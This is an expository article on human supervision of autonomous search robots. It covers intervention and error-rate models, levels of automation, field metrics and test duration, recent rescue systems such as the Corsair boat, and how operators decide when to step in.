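# Human Supervision of Autonomous Search Robots: Intervention, Error and Control

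## What people still do when robots search

Autonomous search robots are ground vehicles, aircraft and boats that look for people or objects in places where human searchers would be slow or in danger, such as collapsed mines and buildings, open country and the sea. They plan their own routes, steer around obstacles and scan their camera images for signs of a target. People still choose the search area, watch the robot's progress, help when it gets into trouble and judge whether a warm shape in an image is a survivor or a rock.

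Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, in which a machine acts by itself while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who wrote the standard treatment, *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992), emphasized timing. The person programs the computer only now and then, receives information from it continually, and leaves the fast loop of sensing and acting to the machine. A slow radio link therefore does less harm than it would if the person steered the robot directly, because it delays the next task but not the robot's braking.

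The operator supervises one or more robots, usually from a distance. An intervention is any operator action that changes what a robot would otherwise have done. One person cannot always do all the work. Ray, a developer of the drone-search software SAFARI, recalls in Aerospace America that some operations might need one person to fly a single drone and two more to direct the search, talk to other responders and study the images. He wants the software to let one person with little or no piloting skill direct the search. Automatic flight removes the pilot's job, but someone still has to do the other two people's work.

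### From launch to a confirmed find

The following mission is invented, but teams in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US contest for robots in tunnels and caves, faced a similar task.

Part of a mine has collapsed and two miners are missing. A rescue team sends in a tracked robot with a laser scanner, a video camera and a thermal camera. An operator on the surface loads the mine plan, draws a boundary around the eastern galleries and marks one of them as a priority area. A priority area changes the order in which the robot explores, but the robot's planning software still chooses the route. A waypoint is more specific because it gives a single point on the map that the robot must drive to. When the operator works mainly through tasks and priority areas, the mode is called directed autonomy.

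The robot now explores by itself. It drives to the nearest edge of its map, scans, adds the scan to the map and selects the next edge. For twenty minutes the operator only watches. Then the robot reaches a plastic sheet that hangs across the gallery to guide the ventilation air. The scanner registers the sheet as a solid surface, the software maps it as a wall, and the robot turns back. No alarm sounds, because the software has detected no fault. The operator has seen the sheet move in the video. She sets a waypoint beyond it, but the planner rejects the command because the map shows a wall in the way. So she switches to teleoperation (direct remote steering), drives the robot through the sheet and hands control back.

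Forty metres further on, one of the robot's tracks sinks into mud and keeps turning. The operator presses the emergency stop, which cuts the motors whatever the planner commands. She then studies the rear camera feed and backs the robot out under manual control.

These ways of working differ in what happens when the operator looks away. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) drew conceptual curves of performance against time without attention. Performance under teleoperation starts high but collapses almost at once, while under full autonomy it starts lower and stays level. It declines gradually under schemes in between, such as giving the robot a single waypoint or a script of several points, which occupies it for longer. The level line is too favorable to autonomy, because a robot that mistakes a curtain for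 a wall can spend an hour on the wrong side of it. Crandall and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect a robot to tolerate less neglect in an environment with more clutter and more branches. They also include a delay when the operator returns, because performance can keep falling while she works out what has happened, for example if the robot's track is still digging into mud.

After fifty minutes the robot sends a candidate detection, which is an image or sensor reading flagged as a possible target for review. The thermal image shows a warm patch near the floor. The operator opens the video frame, recognises the housing of a pump that ran until the collapse, and rejects the detection. A second, fainter detection follows, half hidden by fallen timber. The video frame shows a strip of reflective tape and little else, so she sets a waypoint two metres to the left for a better angle.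 The new view shows that the tape is on a jacket with an arm in it, and she accepts the detection.

Her acceptance puts a position on the map that the whole rescue team uses. The rescue leader then has to weigh the state of the roof and decide, entirely outside the robot system, whether to send anyone in.

### How a search goes wrong

The curtain and the mud both caused movement failures. A robot can also overturn, fall, or lose track of its position. An operator soon notices when a robot's dot stops moving on the map. It is harder to notice when a robot turns back from a passage it could have used, because it still appears to be working normally on the screen.

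Turning back also leaves an area unsearched, but a robot can miss places even when it drives well. It may travel the whole length of a gallery without pointing a camera into a side niche. If the map records only where the robot has been, the gallery will appear fully searched. The operator needs a separate record of what the sensors have covered.

Detection errors are either missed targets or false alarms. A missed target is a person in view whom the software did not flag or the operator rejected. A false alarm is an object, such as the pump, that the software flags as a person. Rejecting it takes the operator a few seconds, but if she accepts it, rescuers may walk under an unsafe roof for nothing.

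A rough calculation puts these losses on one scale. Suppose that the missing person is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area and that the steps are independent. Then

P(find) = P(sensors cover the spot) × P(software flags the person) × P(operator accepts)

With invented values of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the result is 0.684, so the search misses almost one person in three, although none of the figures looks alarming by itself. Flawless review by the operator would raise the result to 0.72, while full coverage would raise it to 0.76. On these numbers, an operator who attends only to the picture queue is working on the smallest loss, and the unvisited gallery deserves some of that time. Failures of movement enter the formula as lower coverage, because a robot stuck in mud can't search any new ground.

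Autonomy errors are mistakes the robot would make if nobody intervened. System errors are those that remain after both the robot and the operator have acted, and these are the ones that endanger the missing miners. The operator can correct the robot's errors or introduce her own. She got the robot through the curtain, but she could also have dismissed the faint detection with one careless click and lost a man the software had found.

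### The supervisor's roles and the levels of automation

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. In the mine, planning meant choosing the eastern galleries and deciding how much risk to the robot was worth taking. Teaching meant putting the plan into a form the computer could execute, here a boundary and a priority mark. Monitoring took most of the hour, and intervening took a few minutes, at the curtain and in the mud. Learning comes afterwards, when the team notes that the scanner registers ventilation sheets as walls and changes the software or the instructions before the next mission.

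Better driving software reduces how often people need to intervene, and perhaps how much they need to monitor, but it has much less effect on their planning and learning. A robot that never got stuck would still need someone to decide which galleries to search first.

Crandall and colleagues use four categories to grade how much of the work the robot does. Teleoperation and supervisory control are at the two ends, and shared control and traded control fall between them. In shared control, the robot combines the operator's commands with its own assessment of the surroundings. In traded control, the operator and robot take turns. Crandall and colleagues class their own waypoint and script schemes as traded control.

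The best-known scale is older and comes from a 1978 report on undersea teleoperators by Sheridan and William Verplank. It has ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without regard to the person. Levels five and six matter a good deal in search. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. If the operator is away from the screen when a drone proposes dropping a lifebuoy, the drone will wait for approval at level five but drop the lifebuoy at level six once the time runs out.

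A single level for a whole robot hides such differences, so Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers set separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A search robot can then rank near the top for driving and at level five for the drop.

According to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026), the US Navy plans "Delegated Autonomy Levels" to define what a unit can do independently, based partly on how well it can sense its surroundings and pick out what matters. The levels would cover both crewed and uncrewed units, so they set what a unit is permitted to do, and a machine may be able to do more than its level allows.

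### Where people sit in the systems of 2026

The word "autonomous" appears in the coverage of all four systems in the table below. Ribbit, a Canadian aviation company, and the National Research Council of Canada (NRC) flew a Cessna 150 and a Bell 412 helicopter in a joint search trial near Ottawa in May 2026. The Corsair, a 24-foot uncrewed boat built by the Texas company Saronic, picked up two US Army aviators off Oman on 8 June after their Apache helicopter went down. Students at the Indian Naval Academy built a pair of drones that find a person in the water and deliver a lifebuoy. The Technical University of Denmark (DTU) is developing a drone that takes off from a ship when someone falls overboard.

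| System | Launch | Steering | Confirming the find | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbit and NRC trial | One mission commander directs both aircraft | Software, with a safety pilot aboard each aircraft | Unclear | Helicopter flies a simulated evacuation |
| Corsair rescue | US forces dispatch the boat | Remote operator, by officials' account | Unclear | Aviators board the boat; a helicopter later hoists them up |
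| Indian Naval Academy pair | Lifebuoy drone leaves after software flags a person | Lifebuoy drone follows GPS | Software flags; operator decides on the drop | Lifebuoy falls only on the operator's command |
| DTU drone (prototype) | Automatic, after confirmation that someone is overboard | Software | Software | Drone is to drop a life jacket; the crew recovers the person |

Accounts of the Corsair rescue conflict on who steered the boat. According to the summary in the OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026), which is labelled "AI generated", the boat found and rescued the two aircrew autonomously. DefenseScoop (2026) called the operation the US military's first publicised use of an autonomous surface vessel to retrieve downed aircrew in real warfare. "Autonomous" there describes the type of boat and leaves open who steered it that night. *Drone rescue highlights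 US Navy's autonomous push*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, cites military officials who told US media that an operator piloted the boat remotely.

The official statements do not settle whether a person steered the drone boat remotely or it steered itself. CENTCOM's *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026) credits Task Force 59, the Navy's unit for uncrewed systems in the region, among several supporting units but does not mention a drone. The command's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, later confirmed the boat's part to TWZ for *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* and described it as "operated by" the task force, which fits either possibility. Saronic confirmed that its "autonomous surface vessel" located and recovered the crew, according to Defence Blog's *Saronic’s drone boat made history rescuing Apache crew off Oman* (2026).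 TWZ also notes that human operators stay in the loop by datalink when Corsairs work alone or in swarms.

The claim that the boat was piloted remotely is better supported, because it comes from officials, though unnamed and quoted second-hand, while the rival version comes from an automatic summary. The boat may still have driven itself part of the way. A human certainly chose to send it. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) carries a Reuters account in which Hawkins said the drone was chosen for its proximity and capability. In December a Corsair reportedly rescued an F-16 pilot near the Strait of Hormuz, but even the boat's involvement in that rescue is known only from unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Saronic Corsair* (2026).

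The claim that the Canadian trial was autonomous comes from Ribbit's own announcement, which AVweb reported. One commander directed two aircraft, an operation that involved three people counting the safety pilots. The missing person was simulated, and several of the participating drones were virtual. The helicopter side has a longer record. The National Research Council of Canada's *NRC researchers conduct one of the first completely autonomous flights* dates the first flight trials of its self-flying helicopter project to March 2022. AVweb does not report how often the safety pilots took the controls in May. The description "autonomous, with safety pilots aboard" would fit a flight whether they never took the controls or did so every ten minutes.

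The two lifesaving drones for people in the water differ most in who confirms the find. In an interview carried by Asianet Newsable, Midshipman Sudhanshu Tanwar, one of the Indian developers, explained that an image-recognition model flags a possible person, a second drone flies out with a lifebuoy, and an operator must order the drop. The operator has limited time to decide. By Tanwar's figures, the lifebuoy drone flies for 25 minutes at up to 40 km/h, so each kilometre takes at least a minute and a half each way. At top speed, it reaches a person 5 km out in 7.5 minutes and can wait 10 minutes before turning back. At 8 km it can wait one minute, and at the stated operating radius of 10 km it could not return on these figures. The operator can study the picture during the outward flight, but a second look from directly above may last only seconds.

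DTU's drone has no such check in its planned sequence. New Atlas' *Life-saving autonomous drone could find people who fall off ships* describes it as working "without human intervention", which saves time. In water of 4 to 10 °C, a person may survive 30 to 60 minutes, or up to three hours with a life jacket, so dropping a jacket by mistake seems less harmful than a minute's delay. A false alarm matters more if the drone carries only one jacket, because it uses up the one meant for the person. DTU expects the drone to locate more than 80% of people in distress, but that figure is a projection, since the tests so far used a mannequin in a heated vest, on land and over the Kattegat strait. The crew still has to pull the person out, and someone or something has to confirm before take-off that a person has gone overboard. New Atlas does not specify who or what gives that confirmation.

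People are hardest to replace in that last step. The Apache's crew were fit enough to get into the Corsair by themselves, according to an official in ABC7's *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that robots have limited value for the severely injured when no medics are at hand. An aviator with two broken arms could still have needed someone to lift him into the boat after it reached him.

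## How intervention rates and error rates are connected

Even a full count of the safety pilots' takeovers in the Canadian trial would not be enough to determine how well the software flew. Takeovers can be rare because the software flies well or because the pilot has stopped paying attention. Calculating an error rate from an intervention rate requires several other quantities, which can be identified using elementary probability.

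### A model with five probabilities

Divide a mission into decision points, the moments when the robot commits itself to something, such as turning back from a gallery or flagging a warm patch as a person. At each point the robot is about to act rightly or wrongly, and the operator either intervenes or leaves it alone. Five probabilities describe what can happen:

- p is the chance of an autonomy error.
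- h is the chance that the operator intervenes when there is such an error.
- f is the chance of an unneeded intervention when the robot would have done well.
- r is the chance that a needed intervention repairs the error.
- b is the chance that an unneeded intervention causes an error.

The operator intervenes on a real error with probability ph and without need with probability (1 − p)f. Both can't happen at the same decision point, so the two add up:

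Intervention rate = ph + (1 − p)f

An autonomy error disappears only if the operator intervenes and the repair works, which has probability hr. The rest survive, and unneeded interventions add some new errors:

System error rate = p(1 − hr) + (1 − p)fb

With no operator at all, the system error rate would simply be p. The operator takes phr away from that and adds (1 − p)fb, and so helps on balance only if

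phr > (1 − p)fb

In the invented mine mission, the operator's driving the robot through the plastic sheet counts on the left side of this inequality, while steering around a puddle the robot would have crossed and putting a track into the mud beside it counts on the right.

This simplified model counts every error equally, so a wasted minute weighs as much as a missed miner. It treats each decision point as separate from the one before, although a robot that wrongly turns back will make all its later decisions in the wrong gallery. It also holds the five numbers fixed, but in practice they affect each other. For instance, operators tend to watch less closely once failures become rare. The value of r has to account for late commands, because even a correct command repairs nothing if it arrives after the robot has tipped over.

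### Two teams with the same intervention rate

In this example, two teams both have r = 0.8 and b = 0.1. Team A's operator misses half of the robots' errors but rarely intervenes unnecessarily (p = 0.10, h = 0.5, f = 0.02). Team B has robots that make fewer errors and an operator who catches most of them but intervenes unnecessarily more often (p = 0.02, h = 0.9, f = 0.05). The table gives the expected numbers per 1,000 decision points for both teams and for two variants of team B.

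| | Autonomy errors | Interventions (needed + unneeded) | Errors repaired | Errors caused | System errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 | 68 (50 + 18) | 40 | 1.8 | 61.8 |
| Team B | 20 | 67 (18 + 49) | 14.4 | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Team B, h down to 0.4 | 20 | 57 (8 + 49) | 6.4 | 4.9 | 18.5 |
| Team B, radio link lost | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Teams A and B both intervene at about 6.7% of decision points, but the system error rate is about 6.2% for A and 1.05% for B. Someone who saw only the intervention logs would think the two teams performed equally well.

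Nearly half of team B's remaining errors (4.9 of 10.5 per thousand) come from the interventions themselves, so the team ought to focus on reducing unneeded interventions. Halving them would lower system errors to about 8 per thousand without extra vigilance, whereas catching every autonomy error would lower system errors only to 8.9.

If the operator of team B tires and h falls to 0.4, the system error rate rises to 1.85%, compared with 2% with no operator. Supervision then prevents only one or two errors per thousand decisions. The intervention rate hardly changes, because most of this operator's interventions were already unneeded and those continue. If h drops below about 0.31, the team would make fewer errors without the operator.

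Improving the robots can also make the operator do more harm than good. If team B's operator is fully alert and the other values stay the same, this happens once p falls below about 0.7%, because very few errors are left to correct while unneeded interventions continue at the same rate.

### What a low rate can mean

A low intervention rate can come from good robots, an inattentive operator or a dead radio link. The dead link is the most awkward case because the log then shows a robot that worked for an hour without help. Fong, Kaber and colleagues list delay, jitter and limited bandwidth in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* among the factors that can bias any measurement of how people and robots work together.

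A team can interpret the intervention rate only alongside an independent count of errors, and the best place to look for errors is at the decision points where nobody intervened. In the model, the operator lets an error pass at a share p(1 − h) of all decision points, which is 50 per thousand for team A, 2 for team B and 12 for team B with the tired operator. A reviewer who checks recordings of the decision points without interventions can therefore distinguish three situations that look almost alike in the intervention log. The reviewer should not be the operator and should not rely on the robot's fault log, which in the mine contained nothing about the curtain.

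Interventions are harder to judge because, once the operator takes over, nobody can see what the robot would have done. Engineers can replay the recorded sensor data through the planning software to see its next choice, but the replay soon diverges from the real mission. Any count of needed and unneeded interventions will therefore always be partly an estimate.

*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) analyses experiments on a simulated search-and-rescue task, in which one person sent vehicles into a maze to collect objects and had to get them out before time expired. Operators made a fairly similar number of interactions per minute with teams of six and eight vehicles, but they lost more vehicles with eight. Each vehicle in the larger team received about a quarter less attention. The interaction rates differed mainly in the last minute, when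 operators of eight vehicles issued a burst of rerouting commands, often too late, to rescue vehicles they should not have sent in. In the model's terms, h rose at the end while r fell sharply.

Researchers rarely measure the model's branches separately, but Prabhala and Gallimore (2004) came close in *Investigation of Error Rates When Controlling Multiple Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles*. Twelve volunteers supervised three simulated aircraft while software identified targets for them. In one condition, the software was right only half the time. Operators' final identifications were correct for 86.1% of the targets the software had identified correctly and 85.2% of those it had got wrong. If targets left unidentified count as errors, hr was about 0.85 and fb about 0.14.

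These operators helped a great deal, because the software alone was no better than a coin toss. By the inequality, though, the same operators would make results worse if the software erred on fewer than about 14% of targets, assuming they behaved the same way, which is doubtful. Their pooled accuracy was roughly 86% with the software on, compared with 89.7% without it and about 96% when they could switch it on and off themselves. The pooled figure alone would not have shown the two branches behind it.

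### When the same cases defeat robot and operator

The system error formula is correct as long as h is the chance that the operator intervenes on the errors the robot actually makes. Teams usually measure something else. For example, they might insert artificial errors throughout an ordinary mission and count how many the operator catches. If the robot fails mostly in dust and darkness, where the operator can't see much either, that test overestimates h.

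In another version of the team B example, 10% of the decision points are hard. The robot errs at 1% of the easy points and 11% of the hard ones, which still averages 2%. The operator would catch 95% of errors at easy points and 45% at hard points, which averages 90% across all points. But more than half of the robot's errors happen at the hard points, so h, weighted by where the errors occur, is only 0.675. The errors that get past the operator rise from the expected 2 per thousand decision points to 6.5, and the system error rate is 1.41%, a third higher than the 1.05% the team expects.

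Reliability engineers write this with a correction term. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied specialists who look for breast cancer in X-ray images with the help of a program that marks suspicious features. For the chance that both overlook a cancer, they give

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

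Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, here the difficulty of a case for the machine and its difficulty for the person. In the example of team B it is 0.0045, more than twice the product of 0.002 expected if the two were independent. Designers of search robots should want a negative covariance, which occurs when each side is strong where the other is weak. For example, the laser scanner failed on the ventilation sheet, but the sheet was obvious to anyone watching the video. Thick smoke, however, would blind both the video camera and the person relying on it.

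The same paper includes a worked example, with invented values of realistic size, on where to improve a machine. Nine cases in ten are easy. In these, the person fails 14% of the time when the program has marked the right features and 18% when it hasn't. In difficult cases, the person fails 40% and 90% of the time, respectively. Cutting the program's misses tenfold in the easy cases lowers the overall failure rate from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same cut in the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. For search, this suggests that making a detector even better at spotting people on open ground would add little, because operators find those people anyway. As long as the person fails in 14% of easy cases even with a perfect prompt, better software can't lower the failure rate in those cases any further than that.

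An operator may fail because the robot failed. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of someone who doesn't react to a dangerous situation because the computer raised no alarm. Strigini and his co-authors had already pointed out that people may also fail more often when the machine does simply because the cases are harder, without the machine influencing them. These two explanations are hard to tell apart in a mission log. One could show operators the same recorded scenes with and without the robot's markings and see whether their misses change.

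*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software assurance, expects people to share fewer blind spots with a machine than a similar machine would. But it also cites Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams who worked independently made correlated mistakes, and it treats the independence of a given person from a given machine as something to measure. It says a badly organised review can easily destroy that independence. The same ought to hold for search, because an operator who sees only the frames the software has flagged cannot find a person it overlooked.

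### Counting interventions in the field

Field teams usually measure interventions by time or distance rather than by decision point, since nobody agrees on where one decision point ends and the next begins. The standard figures are the mean time between interventions, which is how long a robot works by itself on average before someone steps in, and the mean distance between interventions, in metres. Both come from research on self-driving cars.

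*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) shows how much bookkeeping goes into such a figure. A four-legged robot surveyed trees in Finland, Britain and Switzerland on 16 missions, while a safety operator walked behind it with a remote control. The team split each mission into N autonomous segments and took the average:

Mean time between interventions = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

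where tᵢ is the duration of a segment. Some safety operators reacted sooner or more often than others, so the team merged all commands within a 10-second window into one intervention. Three taps on the stick in 10 seconds count once, and the same three taps spread over a minute may count as three.

Small choices in how to calculate the average time between interventions change the result considerably. In the first Finnish mission, two interventions split the autonomous time into three segments averaging 176 seconds, but dividing the same total by the number of interventions gives 264 seconds. In a mission without interventions, the "time between interventions" is just the length of the mission, which was 461.5 seconds in one Swiss case. If that robot had walked for another hour without an intervention, the figure would have been about nine times as high. Together, the 16 missions contain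 67 interventions in 2.8 hours, or one every two and a half minutes.

Terrain affects intervention rates at least as much. On 8 July 2024, the robot needed seven interventions in 14 minutes in a Swiss forest. The next day, on a smaller plot in the same forest, it needed one intervention across three missions totaling 22 minutes. The paper warns that the changing conditions and software make it difficult to claim specific achievements for the robot's autonomy.

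Other teams use a fixed rule, rather than the operator's judgement, to decide when to intervene. In *WildOS* (2026), which describes search software for a robot dog, the operator intervenes when the robot has made no progress towards its goal for more than 60 seconds while staying within a 10-metre radius. The operator then drives it about five metres along the path it had failed to choose and hands control back. In a test with a dead end, WildOS needed no interventions, while an older program, which had no memory of where it had been, needed one in each of three runs.

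A fixed rule keeps operators from intervening out of nervousness, so f should be close to zero, and it makes runs comparable. But it misses some problems. WildOS's developers report that it can swing back and forth between distant parts of the search area, and a robot that does so over more than 10 metres would never trigger the rule. If the operator has to stop the robot to prevent a collision, the run counts as a failure, not an intervention, so readers need both the failure and intervention columns. In a second test, around a fence, three programs all needed zero interventions although their average routes ranged from 117 to 151 metres, a difference of almost 30% that the intervention count doesn't capture.

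*Habilis-β* (2026) tests robot arms in hour-long runs and records an intervention when the robot exceeds the task's time limit or the operator aborts, for example with an emergency stop. A longer time limit would lower the count even if the robot stayed the same. The Australian research agency CSIRO counted only emergency stops in its field trials, a measure that is harder to dispute but leaves out all gentler corrections.

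An intervention rate can also measure duration. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines it as the share of time steps with an active intervention, averaged over all trials, so a one-minute takeover counts as much as sixty one-second stops. The definition includes the robot's own requests for help, so the rate depends on how readily the robot asks. The paper therefore recommends that authors publish the detector's settings with the rate.

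Fong and colleagues reserve the word "intervention" for unplanned interactions. They suggest recording how long each one takes and how well it works, which comes close to measuring r. They also propose the ratio of operator time to robot time, so five minutes of planning for an hour of successful driving gives 1:12. A team that reports only unplanned interactions can improve its figures by writing more waypoints into the plan, but the time ratio would include the extra planning time.

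A team can lower its hourly intervention rate simply by letting the robots stand still. *MOSAIC* (2026) reports on a team of several robots that rehearsed a lunar mission. Their autonomy ratio was 86%, and they spent only 8.45% of mission time in unscheduled manual operation. In the same test the robots were down for 52% of the time, or 37.8% if one robot whose states the system mislabelled is excluded. Some of this downtime was spent waiting before the start and between tasks. The team was not manipulating its results, since it published all the figures, but the 86% alone does not show how long the robots were down.

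### How long a test has to run

It takes a lot of testing to show that failures are rare. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. T hours without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/T. To show with the same confidence that a robot averages at least 100 hours between failures, a team must run it for about 300 hours without one.

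The two Swiss missions with no interventions lasted 15 minutes in total, which by this calculation shows only that the robot could average at least five minutes between interventions under those conditions. A similar calculation for whole runs shows that three clean runs out of three, as WildOS achieved at the dead end, are compatible with an intervention in up to 63% of future runs. The explanation of why the older program kept going back to the dead end, that it stored no map of places it had tried, is stronger evidence than the count.

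The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures are observed. With k independent failures, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±2/√k as a share of the estimate, so it takes about 100 failures to estimate a rate to within 20%. For a robot that fails every 20 hours, that means 2,000 hours of operation. Clustered failures provide less information than the same number of independent ones, and in the forest the safety operators tended to intervene repeatedly in certain parts of a mission.

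Comparing two conditions takes even more data. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in team B's system error rate from 1.05% to 1.85% requires about 3,500 decision points from before the rise and 3,500 from after, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Detecting the same decline in attention from the intervention rate, which falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, requires about 9,000 from each period.

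### Published failure rates

The most often quoted failure figures for ground robots are now old. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) pooled ten studies of 15 robot models used in urban search and rescue or by the military, including in the response at the World Trade Center. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours. One of the studies, from 1997, recorded 35 failures in 32 days. The sources of failure varied between studies. Effectors (the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings) accounted for half of the failures in one study, and the control system accounted for 54% in another. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) gives the same range for the mean time between failures, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since it comes from the same group and builds on its earlier data.

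Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, adds that the result depends on what counts as a failure, which may explain part of the spread. In two of the studies she examined, people could repair two-thirds of the failures on the spot. This is much less help in a collapsed mine, where nobody can walk up to the robot to repair it.

The newest large dataset comes from Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle for deep-sea research that works far from anyone who could repair it. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed reports from 445 Sentry dives up to 2024, covering about 5,400 hours. They counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, including bad weather and human planning mistakes. By this standard, 192 dives (43.1%) had a failure event, but only 24 (5.4%) ended in mission failure.

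| Robots and period | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robots, studies up to 2005 (history) | Failures, by varying criteria | One per 6 to 20 hours |
| Sentry, dives up to 2024 | Dives with any departure from the plan | 43.1% of dives, or one per 28 hours |
| Sentry, same dives | Missions aborted | 5.4% of dives, or one per 225 hours |
| Legged forest robots, 2023–2024 | Safety operator's commands, merged over 10 seconds | One per 2.5 minutes |

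The hourly values for Sentry and the forest robots come from dividing the published totals. Sentry had only 24 aborted missions, so its true interval could plausibly be anywhere from 150 to 350 hours. The 28-hour figure is probably too long, because a dive with three separate problems counts only once.

The first two rows do not show that robots have become more reliable since 2005, because a vehicle in open water has no rubble to climb and the definitions differ. The gap between 43.1% and 5.4% shows that most departures from a plan need not ruin a mission, but it is not the same as the gap between autonomy errors and system errors. Some of the 168 dives that deviated and still succeeded would have succeeded without help, and others succeeded because of the vehicle's own recovery software, so the operator's share of these successes is unknown.

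The way Thierauf and Scheutz coded the reports also has a weakness. Two language models classified each dive, and people checked the cases where the models disagreed, which was 123 of 387 for the more detailed categories. If both models made the same mistake, the case would not have gone to a person for checking. The covariance problem therefore affects the measurement of failures too.

The forest robots stepped over branches with a person a few metres behind them, and most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds. Carlson and Murphy would have counted few of these interventions as failures. A team planning a mission needs figures from conditions like its own, and *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* extends the mean time to failure by making the failure rate depend on operating conditions. A mine rescue team would have to collect those figures in wet galleries and dust,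 and at one failure every 20 hours, it would need 300 hours underground to observe about 15 failures.

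## How operators decide when to step in

In the five-probability model, h and f (the chances of a needed and an unneeded intervention) are fixed numbers. In a real mission, they result from a decision the operator makes many times an hour, often within seconds. She must notice that something may be wrong, judge whether the robot will recover by itself, compare the likely consequences of waiting and acting, and choose an action. If she doesn't intervene in a stall, the intervention log doesn't show whether she missed it and needs a better display, or saw it and decided, perhaps rightly, to give the robot another minute.

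### How often to look

Sheridan modeled the first step mathematically in 1970. A supervisor looks at a process, sets the controls as well as the information allows, and turns to something else. Each look takes attention from other work, but the information from the last look gradually goes out of date. Sheridan asked how long the supervisor should wait before looking again.

A simple version for a search robot needs only two costs. Each look takes a seconds of the operator's attention, and a stall that nobody has noticed wastes search time. If stalls occur at random at a rate of λ per second and the operator looks every T seconds, a stall goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average. If a second of her attention is worth as much as a second of the robot's time, then

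Loss per second = a/T + λT/2

which is smallest when T = √(2a/λ).

If each look takes 5 seconds and the robot stalls once every 20 minutes, the best interval between looks is about 110 seconds. If the robot enters rubble and stalls every 5 minutes, the interval falls to 55 seconds, so the operator needs to look only twice as often when stalls are four times as frequent. The interval doesn't have to be exact, since looking twice or half as often as is best raises the loss by 25%.

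People seem inclined to look too often. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, asked participants to predict a randomly drifting signal and let them choose how far ahead to predict before taking another sample. The score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared prediction errors. Participants tended to avoid long intervals even when one was the best choice.

With practice, people can learn to check a changing display about as often as they need to. In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders had observers watch four voltmeters whose needles fluctuated at different speeds. After several hours, they looked at each dial about as often as the sampling theorem requires, which is at least twice per cycle of its fastest fluctuation. An operator who has watched many missions may also learn to look more often at a robot in rubble than at one in a long straight gallery.

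All these models assume that an operator who looks at a robot will see the problem. That is true of a robot that has stopped moving, but not of the one that turned back at the ventilation sheet. To notice that error, the operator had to know where the robot should have gone, and she could not have learned that by looking more often.

### How long to wait

Once the operator has noticed a stall, she has to decide how long to give the robot. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of stalls are permanent and that the rest clear by themselves after 10 seconds on average, with the same chance of clearing in every second. After t seconds, the chance that a continuing stall is permanent is

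q(t) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7e^(−t/10))

The chance that the stall will not end on its own is 30% at the start, 54% after 10 seconds, 76% after 20 and 90% after 30. It rises even though the robot gives no new signal, because most temporary stalls would have ended by then.

To decide when to step in, the operator needs to know more than q, the probability that the stall won't clear on its own. Suppose an intervention sets her back the equivalent of 60 seconds of ordinary search time, counting her attention, the interruption and the risk that she makes things worse. During each further second of waiting, the stall clears with a probability of about (1 − q)/10, which saves those 60 seconds. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as 60 × (1 − q)/10 is greater than c, the loss from one more second stuck.

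| Cost of a second stuck (c), in seconds of ordinary search time | Best time to step in | Chance by then that the stall is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | after 32 s | 92% |
| 1 | after 25 s | 83% |
| 2 | after 15 s | 67% |
| 3 | after 8 s | 50% |
| 4 | after 2 s | 33% |
| 4.2 or more | at once | 30% |

Losing a second might matter little if the robot is searching an area that another robot has already covered, but a lot if water is rising in the gallery. When a delay matters a lot, the operator should act even though the robot would probably recover without her. That is the right decision even if the intervention is later logged as unneeded.

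With c = 1, the average loss per stall is about 35 seconds under the best rule and 60 seconds if the operator always steps in at once. Any waiting time between 15 and 40 seconds gives an average loss within about two seconds of the best, so a rough rule is good enough. Her belief about how many stalls are permanent matters more. By the same calculation, she would step in after 12 seconds if she thinks 60% are permanent, and after 38 seconds if she thinks 10% are.

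The calculation also assumes that a stall is equally likely to clear in any second. Planning software may instead retry at set intervals, for example by backing up and looking for another route after 20 seconds. The operator should then wait until just after the retry before stepping in, which she can do only if she knows about it.

### The choice of action

The waiting time also depends on what the operator intends to do. Under the rule, if setting a new waypoint loses the equivalent of 10 seconds, she should set it at once. If steering manually loses two minutes of search time, she should wait 32 seconds. It can therefore make sense to try a new waypoint early and hold off on manual steering.

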